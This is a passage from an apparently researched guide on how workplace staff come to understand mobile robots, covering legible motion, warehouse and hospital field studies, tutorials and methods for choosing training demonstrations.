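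Both judgements also affected whether participants let the drone decide, and they predicted those choices better than a general rating of trust did. Participants risked only points in an online game, so the exact weights may not hold at work. Still, a manager will learn more by asking staff what they think a robot can do and what they think it will try to do than by asking whether they trust it.

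### Predictable and legible movement

Some of the ambiguity comes from how the machine moves. A robot at work normally takes the most efficient route, which may reveal little about where it is going. People move differently when they want others to understand them. Ho and colleagues had 59 people move to one of three goals on a grid, and told some of them to show a partner which goal held the reward. Those people chose routes that pointed to only one goal more often than the rest did.

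A second experiment, with 58 people, used coloured tiles that could be safe or dangerous. Participants who were showing the task walked across several safe colours and looped back over them instead of taking a shorter, direct route. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program learned more from them than from people who were just doing the task. Staff mostly see a robot just doing the task, which is one reason for trainers to choose demonstrations deliberately.

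Designers can make a robot's goal easier to infer from its ordinary movement. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two qualities that people often confuse. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer expects when she already knows the goal. It is *legible* if it lets her work out the goal quickly when she doesn't. The two can conflict. If a robot drives straight towards one of two neighbouring loading bays, its motion is predictable to a worker who knows which bay it is heading for, but other workers can't tell which one until it has nearly arrived.

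Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give a formula for each. Predictability depends on a cost *C* that the observer expects the robot to keep low, such as the length of its path *ξ*:

predictability = exp(−*C*[*ξ*])

The cheapest path is therefore the most predictable. Legibility depends on how probable each goal *G* looks when the robot has travelled from its start *S* to its present position *Q*. Part of their formula is the same for every goal and cancels out, which leaves:

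*P*(*G* | path so far) = *P*(*G*) exp(*V*<sub>*G*</sub>(*S*) − *V*<sub>*G*</sub>(*Q*)) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all goals

*P*(*G*) is how probable the goal seemed beforehand, and *V*<sub>*G*</sub> is the lowest cost of getting to *G* from the point in brackets. A goal gains probability as the robot reduces the cost that remains to reach it. The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal, *G*\*, over the whole movement:

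legibility = ∫ *P*(*G*\* | path up to time *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* ÷ ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

The weight *f*(*t*) is larger near the start, so a path scores well if it gives the goal away early.

Suppose two bays are 6 metres apart and the robot starts 10 metres from each. The cost in the formula is distance in metres, and both bays seem equally likely at first. If the robot drives 3 metres straight towards the right-hand bay, it is 7.0 metres from that bay and 7.7 from the other, and the formula gives the right-hand bay a probability of about two-thirds. If it instead heads 45 degrees to the right for 3 metres, it is 7.5 metres from the right-hand bay and 9.0 from the left. The probability rises to 82 per cent, but the whole trip is about half a metre longer.

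Dragan and Srinivasa tested the idea by showing 432 people videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human, each reaching for one of two objects. People who saw the more legible movement tended to identify the target correctly sooner, but the effect was small. The direct path matched people's expectations better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB.

When the researchers asked five more people what they expected HERB to do, they got five different answers. One person thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The formulas depend on the cost function that the observer expects the robot to minimise, and people who have never worked with a robot arm may not share one. Regular staff might come to agree on one. Early work by the same group suggests that familiarity helps, but much less for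 movements that look unnatural.

Exaggeration also helps only up to a point. In another experiment, 297 people watched a dot follow one of seven paths, from direct to extremely curved. A moderate curve made the goal clearer, but curving the path more did not make it any clearer still. A follow-up with 90 people examined the first half of the movement. Those who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident about the goal and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither target.

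The method does not work in some layouts. If a robot is heading for the middle of three bays, a swing to either side suggests the wrong bay, so the straight path is the most legible one. A legible path can also pass closer to an obstacle than people expect. In a narrow aisle, the wider path might take up space a worker needs for her cart, and a lit arrow on the robot would be safer.

Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, found that predictable and legible motion helped people and a real robot work together better on a physical task, and increased trust and comfort. An employer's choice between the two depends on who is watching. Regular staff who know that robot 7 always goes to packing do best with the path they expect, while visitors and agency workers may need a more legible path, which makes the robot's destination clear sooner.

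### Showing what the robot cannot do

A failed action is especially hard to interpret because the robot stops before its purpose becomes clear. An arm that grips a shelf and doesn't move might be about to push it, pull it or lift it, or might have crashed. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) developed movements that show both what a robot is trying to do and why it can't.

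The software starts from the movement the robot's hand would have made if the task had succeeded. It looks for a smooth movement in which the elbow, shoulder and base imitate that motion while the hand stays where it got stuck. If a cup is too heavy, the hand holds on to it and the elbow rises. If a shelf won't move, the whole body leans towards it. The robot makes the attempt quickly, returns at a moderate speed and repeats this twice, because people in earlier tests found that version easiest to understand.

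The main study used videos of five such tasks and 120 people. Half saw the new movements, and the rest saw the robot simply repeat the failing action. When asked to rank four possible goals, 95 per cent of those who saw the new movements ranked the right one first, against 60 per cent of those who saw the repetition. The new movements helped most with pushing. They helped less with lifting a cup, because reaching for a cup already makes the goal clear.

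People also got better at identifying the cause, though the improvement was smaller. The correct cause rose from an average rank of third among five options to second. Another option was that the robot was not strong enough, which the researchers accepted as a reasonable interpretation of the same movement.

The method covers only tasks in which the hand should move something and can't. A worker in the aisle could not learn from it that a robot has stopped because its software cannot identify a strip of plastic wrap. Explaining failures of perception requires words, lights or pictures.

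Words and pictures can also help when the cause of a robot's behaviour is no longer visible. *Causal Robot Communication Inspired by Observational Learning Insights* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which a robot had picked up the wrong object, taken a detour round something on the floor and put a part in the wrong section of a tray. Someone had since changed the scene, so people could no longer see why it had done these things. They were best at working out what had happened when the robot replayed its movements, spoke just before each important action and projected markers onto the scene. For the detour, it said that something had been on the floor in front of it, which people could not have learned by watching the now empty floor.

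## What staff learn on the job without being taught

When nobody has explained a robot's behaviour, the people who work beside it learn by watching it, trying things out and asking colleagues. They often become good at working around the robot but still misunderstand why it behaves as it does.

### Five studies in Amazon's warehouses

*But Where Are You Going?!*, by Fraune and Knepper, brings together five studies of what Amazon's warehouse workers need from robots that share their walkways. Like many of the workers, the robots move carts and other loads.

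| Study | Participants | Robot | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus groups | 24 workers, half with experience of the robot | Platform A, a wheeled cage 1.8 metres tall | Wrote down and discussed how people and robots should get past each other |
| Observation | One of the two researchers | None | Moved carts for a shift |
| Turn-signal experiment | 16 people | Platform B, about 1.2 metres tall, with strips of lights | Followed the robot and met it head-on, thinking aloud |
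| Walk-through | 8 workers and 3 general managers | Proteus, a flat robot that lifts carts | Workers walked among three to six robots, thinking aloud; managers held a discussion |
| Acting out | 20 workers and managers | Proteus | Played the parts of robots and people in aisles and at corners |

On the shift without robots, workers had to cooperate to pass each other, because walkways were mostly 1.2 to 1.8 metres wide and a cart nearly filled most of them. Their behaviour showed that they expect whoever can move most easily to give way. Someone with empty hands stepped aside for someone with a load, and a loaded pallet jack made room for a cart, which is harder to steer.

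Amazon trained workers to use voice and hand signals at intersections, but they rarely did. Instead, they judged where a colleague was going by his pallet jack, since empty ones go towards the centre of the building and full ones to the dock doors. A newcomer who knew only the official rules would wait for signals that rarely came.

Robots don't follow these habits unless somebody builds them in. Workers most wanted consistency, with few jerks, no sudden reversing, straight lines, a steady distance from the wall, and the same behaviour whether or not a person was in a hurry. They also wanted to see which way a robot was about to go and where it would end up. One participant suggested a sign on the back of Proteus showing the number of the chute it was heading for. A worker who could read that number would know whether the robot was going to turn off before she reached it.

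Many participants wanted a sign that the robot had sensed them. Most of the groups that acted out encounters wanted the robot to stop at least briefly, and others suggested a beep or a movement of its "eyes". People also asked for training, especially when a robot's purpose or behaviour changed, and wanted to know how to avoid confusing it.

When participants played the robot in a head-on encounter, they pretended to flash an indicator or waved towards the side they would take. None of them exaggerated their path to make their direction clearer, although laboratory studies have found that this can help.

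Some of these wishes conflict. A robot that gives way to a loaded cart but not to a person with empty hands does not behave the same way every time, and only people who know its rule can predict what it will do. The focus groups also wanted robots to stay 3 to 4.5 metres from people, which is impossible when a robot passes someone in a walkway 1.8 metres wide.

The researchers had some influence on the answers. Most people who acted out encounters with robots first assumed the robots would be simple, and were content to adapt as long as the robots were dependable. They asked for right of way only after the researchers suggested that robots might become smarter. Fraune and Knepper warn that people may dislike a behaviour they asked for once they experience it. The researchers had not yet tested the recommendations on the warehouse floor.

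Amazon ran the studies on its own robots with its own employees. They were free to leave and answered anonymously, but people may still hold back criticism of a machine their employer has chosen. The sessions with robots lasted at most about 90 minutes, and only one researcher sorted the comments into themes. During the walk-through, Proteus was still in early testing, and two people stood near each robot to stop it if it did something unexpected, so workers could not learn how it behaved without people standing by. None of the studies measured whether workers' beliefs about the robots were correct, so they are weaker evidence of workers' knowledge than of their preferences.

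### Good brakes do not show that a robot detects people

In the turn-signal experiment, the robot stopped for no apparent reason. One participant commented, "It stopped abruptly, which means it has good braking," and concluded that it could probably stop for a person.

A robot stops for a person only if its sensors detect her, its software treats the detection as a reason to stop, and its brakes work. Fraune and Knepper point out that the participant had evidence only about the brakes.

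The inference is weaker still because the warehouse floor was reflective, and the robots sometimes mistook reflections for objects. The stop the participant saw may have been one of these mistakes. A sensor set to react to faint signals would cause more false stops and might miss fewer people, but a faulty sensor could cause false stops and still miss people. Finding out how the robot responds to people requires a test with a person, or a dummy of the same size, in its way. The test should include awkward cases, such as a figure kneeling or stepping out from between two racks.

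A worker who trusts the robot's brakes may push her cart across its path, expecting it to stop. The halting problem also makes a brief stop a poor sign that a robot has sensed someone. A light that comes on only when the sensors detect a person would be clearer, provided someone tells staff what it means.

Some workers in the turn-signal experiment saw that the existing lights worked like a car's indicators, but others did not, and one suggested adding "a real turn signal". Workers who walked among the Proteus robots each paid attention to the signals that made sense to them, such as movement, lights or sounds, and felt uncomfortable about not knowing what the other signals meant. Two colleagues on the same shift could therefore be relying on different signals without realising it.

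### What years of contact taught hospital staff

A few sessions with a robot may be too few to correct a mistake, and even years of working in the same corridors are not always enough. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup (2021), in *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals*, studied a Danish hospital that had installed mobile robots in 2016 to pull heavy carts through its basement. In May 2020 they interviewed 26 employees, 16 of them kitchen staff, watched two robots at work and had the kitchen staff show them round.

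The robots stopped whenever their sensors detected a possible collision. Staff found the stops annoying and did not realise that they were for safety. Staff were also causing some of the behaviour they complained about. They left boxes and containers in the corridors and, even after four years with the robots, did not know that these could halt a robot, which might then stand there until its battery ran down.

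The hospital had tried to help by marking robot lanes on the floor at corridor junctions. But the robots left their lanes to avoid people and objects, so anyone who relied on the markings learned a false rule. The researchers think a pilot, which the hospital did not run, might have revealed such problems before the full installation.

The kitchen staff did learn that the robots were unreliable. A tablet showed them where each robot was but not what it was doing, and eight of the 16 did some of the robots' tasks themselves. The porters, who got no benefit from the robots and had to drive behind them in narrow corridors, sometimes switched them off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them. This made it even harder for the kitchen staff to learn from experience, because when a robot failed to arrive, they could not tell whether the cause was a technical fault or a colleague's interference.

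People can also learn different things about the same robot in different parts of a building. *Robots in Organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) compared units in a hospital that used an autonomous delivery robot. Staff on the post-partum units made it part of their routine. On the medical units, traffic and clutter stopped the robot, and staff had little tolerance for interruptions and thought it took more effort than it saved. A nurse who moves from one unit to the other could bring advice that was accurate on the old unit but doesn't apply on the new one.

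Asking a colleague works better when someone nearby understands the machine. Sauppé and Mutlu (2015), in *The Social Impact of a Robot Co-Worker in Industrial Settings*, visited three US companies that had owned Baxter, a two-armed robot, for four to eight months. Maintenance staff programmed it and trained others to use it. The operators could not program it, but they could handle common mistakes and reset it, and they called maintenance when that was not enough. Workers relied on cues from the robot to understand its actions, and needed this understanding to feel safe near it. Only three of the 17 people interviewed were operators, so the study shows little about how well operators in general understood the robot.

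### What airport cleaners worked out

Brown and colleagues filmed cleaning robots at a European airport, where passengers met them by chance but cleaners used them every day. In one clip, a robot sweeps in front of a closed gate without bothering anyone until a plane arrives and passengers stream out. The robot gets stuck among them behind a luggage trolley, and a cleaning supervisor has to drive it away by hand.

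The cleaners had learned to prevent such scenes. They preferred to run the robots at night, when the gates were quieter, and took over the controls when a robot got too close to people. They could do this without knowing how the robots planned their routes, because they knew where and when the robots got into trouble. They also knew the airport's busy and quiet times, which the robots had no information about.

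This knowledge is useful but limited. A cleaner who knows that busy gates cause trouble can choose a better time to start the robot, but may not know whether it will move while she is reaching under a bench beside it. The evidence about what the cleaners knew is also thin, because the researchers concentrated on passengers and interviewed only the head of the cleaning unit and two cleaners.

### The extra work

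The airport considered its robots a success, and they did save the cleaners time. But the cleaners also had to position, supervise and maintain them, and sometimes had to clean a floor again after a robot. In the Danish basement, kitchen staff ended up looking after the robots that were supposed to relieve them. *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration at Work* (Tornbjerg Eriksen, 2023), based on fieldwork at three Danish hospitals, also lists increased workload among the main obstacles, along with unrealistic expectations.

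This also happens outside hospitals. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) describes shops and restaurants where staff had to load delivery robots, respond to their alerts and split large orders between several of them. One worker said, "I'm alone at the counter and can't keep up."

Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, estimated when robots would need help from staff. They ran a simulation on 33,079 real transport requests from a German university hospital, with two robots that needed people to load them, receive their deliveries and sometimes clean them. One dispatch rule was designed to forecast how much help each robot would need and to keep delays short. Under this rule, 46 per cent of robot trips began when every porter was busy.

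Sending a robot only when idle workers could serve it halved the calls to staff and reduced delays, mostly because the hospital then used robots less. Average delays were shortest when people carried everything. The researchers had to assume how long loading and cleaning take, so a particular hospital's figures could be quite different.

The timing of a robot's arrival affects what staff learn about it as well as their workload. A porter who has to leave another job to unload a robot is unlikely to stay and find out why it took a longer route, and is more likely to remember only that it was a nuisance. *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed* reports that nurses in Washington State called their hospitals' delivery robots annoying and said they got in the way. The health system introduced 14 of the robots in 2023 and had suspended the programme by 2025. Administrators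 also said that the robots did not make financial sense.

### Trial and error after a tutorial

A tutorial may not reduce the need for guesswork. In *Teaming with a Robot in Mixed Reality*, Leichtmann, Meneweger and colleagues (2024) tested this at a museum in Linz, Austria. Participants worked with a real mobile robot with an arm to clear rubbish from an underwater scene projected on the wall and floor. In one of the three games, the robot pointed at one of three hatches while carrying a capsule towards it, and the player had to guess which hatch it meant.

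Before playing, each player watched one of two tutorials. The basic version took 55 seconds and covered safety and technical details such as the robot's speed, the reach of its arm and the distance it keeps from people. The richer version took three and a half minutes and also covered the robot's light signals and gestures, and the gestures a person could use to call it. The researchers analysed the results of 61 of the 68 people who played.

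The richer tutorial made no significant difference to people's trust in the robot, their willingness to work with it, how well they felt they understood it, or how long they took to finish the games. The groups differed in how capable they felt of working with the robot, but only before they watched a tutorial, so the richer tutorial cannot have caused that difference. Trust rose in both groups after the tutorials and then stayed about the same.

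Participants nevertheless rated the longer, richer tutorial as much more useful. A training manager who relied on feedback forms would have picked it and assumed it worked better. It may still have helped somewhat, since the study was too small to detect a modest effect and the games may have been too easy to reveal one. Most participants also had university degrees and had never used a manufacturing robot, and they spent only a short time with this one.

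Interviews with 37 participants help explain the result. Even people who had seen the richer tutorial were unsure exactly how to make a gesture. If the robot did not respond, they could not tell whether they were too far away, had held their hand at the wrong height or had to wait. They tried again until something seemed to work, then kept doing that. Some did not know whether the robot had reacted to their gesture or would have come anyway, and a few wondered whether it was acting at random.

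Participants also made up their own meanings for the lights at the robot's base. The lights showed only whether the robot was moving or standing still, not whether it had detected a gesture.

The University of Nottingham's *New study finds invisible ‘human work’ allows robots to deliver* (2024) describes a window cleaner who tapped a slowing delivery robot with his foot to get it going. If the robot then speeds up, he may conclude that the tap worked, even though the robot may have been about to speed up anyway. Someone who makes such a gesture every time will never find out that it is unnecessary.

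A tutorial's content may matter more than its length. Leichtmann and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment by Körber and colleagues on automated driving, in which an extra scene about the system's limits changed how much people trusted it and how they watched the road. Leichtmann and colleagues also suggest letting people practise gestures during the tutorial, so that they learn how to make the gestures as well as what they mean.

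### A procedure for the first weeks

An employer can't stop staff from forming theories about a new robot, but can find out what the theories are and correct the dangerous ones. The procedure below draws on practices and problems from these studies. None of the studies tested whether the procedure makes staff more accurate, so it is only a sensible starting point.

1. **Accompanied observation.** For the first few shifts, each worker walks the route with someone who knows the robot and can stop it. She goes once with empty hands and once with her usual cart, and says aloud what she thinks the robot will do and why. Her companion writes this down before correcting her, because a correction that comes too early may keep her from mentioning a mistaken belief.
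2. **A shared record of surprises.** The surprise log gets two more columns, one for the worker's own explanation and one for its status: unchecked, confirmed or wrong. Tricks that seem to work belong in it too, and so do entries from people like the Danish porters, who get nothing from the robot.
3. **Safe trials.** A technician tests the important explanations in a closed aisle, using a dummy in place of a person and keeping the emergency stop within reach. The technician changes one thing at a time and repeats each trial.
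4. **Someone who can confirm or correct.** One named person on each shift has the maker's documents, access to the robot's event record and a contact at the supplier. "Nobody knows yet" is an acceptable answer. Corrections go to everyone who might share the belief, not just to the person who wrote it down.

The named person needs paid time for this, or it becomes one more unnoticed duty. Tornbjerg Eriksen also recommends dedicated support staff and a clear division of responsibility for the robots.

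Some explanations are common enough to check before anyone reports them:

| What staff see | What they may conclude | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stops abruptly in an empty aisle | It would stop for a person | What triggered the stop; what it does when a dummy is in its way |
| It comes over after a wave | The wave called it | Whether it comes just as often without one |
| A light changes after a gesture | It has detected the gesture | What the maker's documents give as the light's meaning |
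| It keeps stopping in one corridor | It is faulty | Whether people leave boxes or carts there |
| It has a marked lane | It will stay in the lane | What it does when something blocks the lane |

The technician could test the wave by letting the robot approach ten times with a wave and ten times without. If it comes over in eight approaches of each set, the wave probably makes little difference. Twenty approaches are too few to rule out a small effect, but a worker who relies on the wave needs it to have a large effect.

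Trials of safety need more caution, because a robot that missed the dummy one time in four would still have about a 6 per cent chance of stopping in all ten trials. Staff trials can therefore show that a belief is wrong, but showing that a robot is safe requires the maker's own safety tests and documents. If the robot fails to stop for a dummy that its safety system should detect, the manager should take it out of service and call the supplier, not just tell staff to be careful.

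Suppose a warehouse worker writes in the record that the robot stopped hard in an empty aisle, and concludes that it would stop for her. The named person finds in the event record that a reflection from a wet patch triggered the stop. In the trials, the robot stops for a dummy standing in the aisle. When the technician pushes the dummy out from between two racks, the robot stops only after touching it, and the supplier confirms that no robot of this type could stop in so short a distance. The entry changes from "unchecked" to "wrong", and the next shift hears that the robot sometimes stops for reflections and that nobody should step out in front of it from between the racks. The manager also has to slow the robot down beside those racks or close the gap, because a worker in a hurry may forget the warning.

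The supplier should also see the record. The company that made the delivery robot in Mutlu and Forlizzi's hospital study used their findings to improve the robot's design, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist*. When a supplier changes how a robot moves, some confirmed entries may become false, so the named person should mark the affected ones as unchecked and tell staff before the robot goes back into use.

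## Choosing which machine behaviour to show staff in training

Once technicians have confirmed how a robot behaves, a trainer can show new staff recordings of it so they have less to guess. Ordinary footage is easy to get, but most of it would show the robot driving down clear aisles. If a robot meets something unusual in its path on one trip in 500, and each trip takes three minutes, a trainee would have to watch 25 hours of footage on average to see it once. Amir and Amir (2018) point out in *HIGHLIGHTS* that people may also give up or stop paying attention before the part that matters.

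A *policy summary* is a short selection of a machine's behaviour that gives an overview of its policy. Some methods select the moments that are most important by the machine's own measure. Others start from what viewers believe about the machine and select the examples most likely to correct their mistakes.

### Moments when the choice matters

Amir and Amir's program, also called HIGHLIGHTS, ranks each moment by the gap between the machine's best and worst available action:

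importance of *s* = highest *Q*(*s*, *a*) − lowest *Q*(*s*, *a*)

As before, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the machine expects if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. Two moments from a warehouse robot's day might look like this:

| Situation | Value of each action | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Three clear routes to packing | 10, 9.5 and 9 | 1 |
| A person steps out ahead | Stop 10, swerve 2, drive on −50 | 60 |

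The robot's choice of route hardly matters, so a clip of it would teach little. The second moment goes into the summary. The program works through simulated runs as follows:

1. It calculates the gap at each moment.
2. If the gap is larger than the smallest one in the collection, the new moment replaces that one.
3. It saves what happened just before and after, so that viewers can follow the scene.
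4. It skips a stretch before it considers another moment, so that clips do not overlap.

The five largest gaps may all come from people stepping out, in which case the five clips would show nothing else. A second version of the program therefore compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the collection, and can replace only that one. A person stepping out with a gap of 62 would replace a similar scene with a gap of 60, but a tight doorway with a gap of 15 would stay in the collection.

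To test the first version, Amir and Amir showed 40 people clips of pairs of Pac-Man-playing programs and asked which one should play on their behalf. The odds of choosing the better player were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of a game, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. People who saw the opening clips did worst when the choice should have been easiest, apparently because the best player took risks early on and looked as if it was about to lose. In a second experiment with 48 people, more varied clips helped people choose between two players close in skill, but made no significant difference for the other pairs.

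These results are encouraging, but warehouse staff have to predict what their robots will do next, not choose between them, and neither experiment measured prediction. Viewers' confidence was also a poor guide to how well they chose. For one pair of players, people chose worse after random clips than after selected ones but were just as confident.

The gap also has weaknesses as a measure. A robot in a narrow aisle could always drive into a rack, so almost every moment there would count as important. A later variant subtracts the second-best value instead of the worst, which gives 0.5 and 8 for the two situations in the table. But if the values were 10, 9.9 and −50, the variant would give only 0.1 even though one of the robot's options was disastrous, so the original measure is the better starting point for safety training.

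Both measures use the machine's own values, so they may miss a critical moment if the machine was badly trained, and they would give no weight to a near miss if it was rewarded only for speed. Many employers also could not get these values from a supplier. A trainer can do something similar by hand by going through recordings and the surprise log and asking, for each scene, what the robot's worst possible action was and who would have been hurt or delayed.

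### Showing where two policies differ

Staff who already know one robot mainly need to see how its replacement differs. Separate summaries of two good robots may show both stopping for people and leave out the situations where they behave differently.

*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) presents a method that runs two programs side by side. The software follows one program and checks at every step what the other would do. When their choices differ, it lets the second program act for a few steps and records both paths before following the first again. The programs then swap roles, because the lead program determines which situations come up. The software ranks each disagreement by how much the two paths' outcomes differ, so a choice between passing a pallet on the left or the right ranks low if both paths lead to equally good positions.

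In one test, 74 people judged three programs that played the game Frogger. For every pair of programs, those who saw the disagreement clips picked the better player significantly more often than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips. Some of the HIGHLIGHTS viewers thought the best player was indecisive, and Amitai and Amir suspect that a single clip of its frog hopping between logs gave this impression. In a second test, 45 people answered questions about the driving styles of simulated cars. The disagreement clips had a clear advantage in only one comparison, partly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane.

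The same idea works for a software update. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had people correct a program in a *grid world*, a simulated board on which a machine moves from square to square. After each of five rounds of corrections, the software offered a new policy that could be better or worse than the old one. Some participants saw both policies on the board where the policies' scores differed most. Others saw them on the board where they had just made corrections, or on a random board. The rest got only a notice of the update.

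Participants who saw the largest difference were significantly better at judging whether an update had helped, especially when it had made things worse. The clips also countered a tendency to assume that feedback always improves a program. A warehouse could ask its supplier for the same kind of comparison before an update goes live, since probably only the supplier can run both versions through the same scenes.

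### Written summaries

A trainer could also describe the robot's habits in words. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) used software to turn 50 recorded runs of a program into text, then used a language model to summarise the patterns. According to one summary, a short-sighted program moved forward until it met an obstacle and kept to the right-hand wall.

Of 192 people who compared such summaries with HIGHLIGHTS videos, 75.5 per cent preferred the text. They then had to match a summary to one of three programs shown on video, and text readers and video viewers did not differ significantly in accuracy. On one of the three questions, the text readers were more confident but not significantly more accurate. As with the longer tutorial at the museum in Linz, people's preferences were not a good guide to their learning.

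Six graduate students who work on such programs checked the summaries point by point. They confirmed about 82 per cent of the points, counting partial agreement as half. All the reviewers of one summary rejected its claim that the program often checked for walls. The students had watched only about two minutes of each program, so they may have failed to confirm some true points.

Several participants liked the text because it gave reasons for the program's actions. But the language model had been given only descriptions of the program's surroundings and actions, so any reason in the text was an inference. A trainer who uses a written summary should check each sentence against the maker's documents and pair the summary with a clip of the behaviour. Admoni and colleagues also suggest combining text and video.

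Staff can understand some written facts about a machine without interpreting them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes summaries that list the landmarks a machine tries to reach. For a warehouse robot, the list might include the pick-up bay, the crossing, the packing station and the charger, and it would fit on a poster.

### Choosing examples that rule out wrong beliefs

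*Machine teaching* is a way to choose a small set of examples that would lead someone to the right rule, given an assumption about how people learn. Lee and colleagues used it in their study of the delivery robot and the mud, assuming that people reason backwards from the robot's actions to the penalties that guide them.

Suppose a warehouse robot stops for anything in its path. Trainees might also believe that it stops only for moving things, only for people, or only for things above knee height. That makes four possible rules, three of them wrong. The robot stops in all of the scenes below, but they are not equally informative:

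| Scene | Wrong rules it excludes | Rules before ÷ rules after |
|---|---|---|
| A worker walks into its path | None | 4 ÷ 4 = 1 |
| A worker stands still in its path | Moving things only | 4 ÷ 3 = 1.3 |
| An empty cart rolls into its path | People only | 4 ÷ 3 = 1.3 |
| A low box lies in its path | All three | 4 ÷ 1 = 4 |

Staff see the first scene most often, but they learn nothing from it about which rule is right. Lee and colleagues' software calculates a similar ratio for every available demonstration and shows the one with the highest. It then updates its estimate of what the learner believes and repeats the process until no demonstration would add information.

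Software that chooses demonstrations also has to work out what learners expect to see. Earlier software compared the robot's route with versions that differed by one odd step, such as going round one patch of mud and then straight through the next. Few people would expect a robot to do that. Lee and colleagues' software instead samples beliefs a learner might hold, works out the whole route a learner with each belief would expect, and looks for a demonstration that contradicts those expectations.

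The new method raised the share of correct predictions in hard layouts from 37 per cent with the earlier method to 44 per cent, but lowered it in easy ones from 90 to 83 per cent. There was no significant difference overall, and learners found the new demonstrations more tiring. The researchers suggest that the first few demonstrations may have been too far from what people expected. A trainer in the warehouse might therefore show the motionless worker first, then the empty cart, and only then the low box, even though the box has the highest ratio. This order would correct one wrong belief at a time.

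The evidence for going from simple to hard is limited. Lee and colleagues also tried gradually introducing the features that affect the robot's score, for instance mud first and charging points later, but this had no effect. Each game had only three such features, perhaps too few for the order to matter.

Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein describe a newer method that scores individual actions in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). They divide the probability of an action under the machine's real priorities by its average probability under the viewer's current beliefs. If the robot stops for a low box 90 per cent of the time and the viewer expects it to stop 30 per cent of the time, the score is 3. They have tried the method in a simulated grid but not yet with people.

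### Teaching, testing and correcting in a loop

However carefully a trainer chooses the clips, some trainees will misread one and carry the mistake into the next. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, tried to catch such mistakes as they arose. Each lesson covered one or two related facts about what the machine avoids or seeks, and went like this:

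1. The learner watches demonstrations that each add one piece of information.
2. She predicts the machine's path in a new scene, which looks different and contains distracting clutter.
3. If she is wrong, she sees the correct path next to her own.
4. She then watches a simpler demonstration aimed at that mistake and takes another test.
5. If she is still wrong, tests and corrections continue until she gets one right, and the next lesson begins.

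The software kept a large set of beliefs the learner might hold, each with a weight. It updated the weights after every demonstration and answer, and used them to pick the next example.

The study compared three groups of 68 people. One had only demonstrations, another also had tests with corrections, and the third had the full loop. The typical number of demonstrations and tests together was the same in each group, so the full loop did not work simply by giving people more material. The researchers measured *regret*, the reward the machine would lose by following the learner's predicted path instead of its own best one. Wrong predictions therefore count for more when they would lose the machine more reward.

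| Teaching | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 |
| With tests and corrections | 0.29 |
| Full loop | 0.24 |

Regret was 43 per cent lower with the full loop than with demonstrations alone. Most of the reduction came from the harder of two games, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The group that received ordinary corrections without remedial examples did not differ significantly from either of the others, so it is unclear how much the remedial examples added.

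Remedial examples seemed to affect how people felt about the lesson. In the harder game, learners who got tests and corrections but no remedial examples found the teaching less usable than those who only watched demonstrations, and several wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion. A trainer who corrects a learner's prediction should have another demonstration ready to show.

The full loop did not change how well people thought they understood the machine. A trainer who asked them would have missed the improvement.

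### Asking for reasons and showing mistakes

In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) added two techniques from school mathematics. Learners watched demonstrations of two simulated robots. One group then predicted the robots' paths in new scenes, and a second group also explained their predictions in writing. A third group saw a wrong path, explained what was wrong with it and then gave their own prediction. Narayan took most of the wrong paths from the most common errors people made in Lee and colleagues' data.

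Thirty-nine people took the first test, and 30 took a second one 24 to 36 hours later. Neither technique had a significant effect on performance in either test. The two groups that gave explanations improved slightly between the tests while the other group got worse, which Narayan takes as a sign of better retention. That difference was not significant either, and with only 8 to 12 people per group at the second test, it could easily be chance. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

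Of the 25 people who gave explanations, 15 mostly reasoned about costs and rewards, and only two mostly copied what they had seen. Those who reasoned this way also tended to predict better, though people who are good at such tasks may be more inclined to think that way. In Lage and colleagues' simulated treatment task, most people described copying. The difference may come from the task, since Narayan's learners worked with simple boards and had to explain their reasoning.

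Asking trainees to explain their answers takes little effort and lets the trainer notice when a right answer comes from a wrong theory. Examples of things the robot does not do need more care, because a trainee may later remember a staged clip as real behaviour. It is safer to draw the wrong path on a still picture and clearly mark it as wrong.

### A training set for the stopped robot

The set below is for the invented warehouse. Suppose the robot follows the earlier rule, stopping when anything is within two metres and waiting until the area has been clear for five seconds. Suppose also that trials have shown the rule covers only the area in front of the robot.

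| Clip | Type | What happens | Wrong belief it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine | A cart crosses in front; the robot stops and moves off five seconds after the cart has gone | "It goes as soon as I'm clear" |
| 2 | Routine | The robot stops before a crossing, another robot passes, and it moves off | "It stopped for me" |
| 3 | Boundary | It is waiting at the crossing with a dummy in front; the crossing clears and it stays | "It goes when the crossing clears" |
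| 4 | Boundary | The same scene with the dummy beside it; the crossing clears and it moves off | "It will wait for me" |
| 5 | Boundary | A low box lies in its path; it stops | "It stops only for people" |
| 6 | Failure | It stops for a strip of plastic wrap and stays until someone removes it | "It will move in a moment" |
| 7 | Failure | A dummy comes out from between two racks; the robot touches it before stopping | "It always stops in time" |

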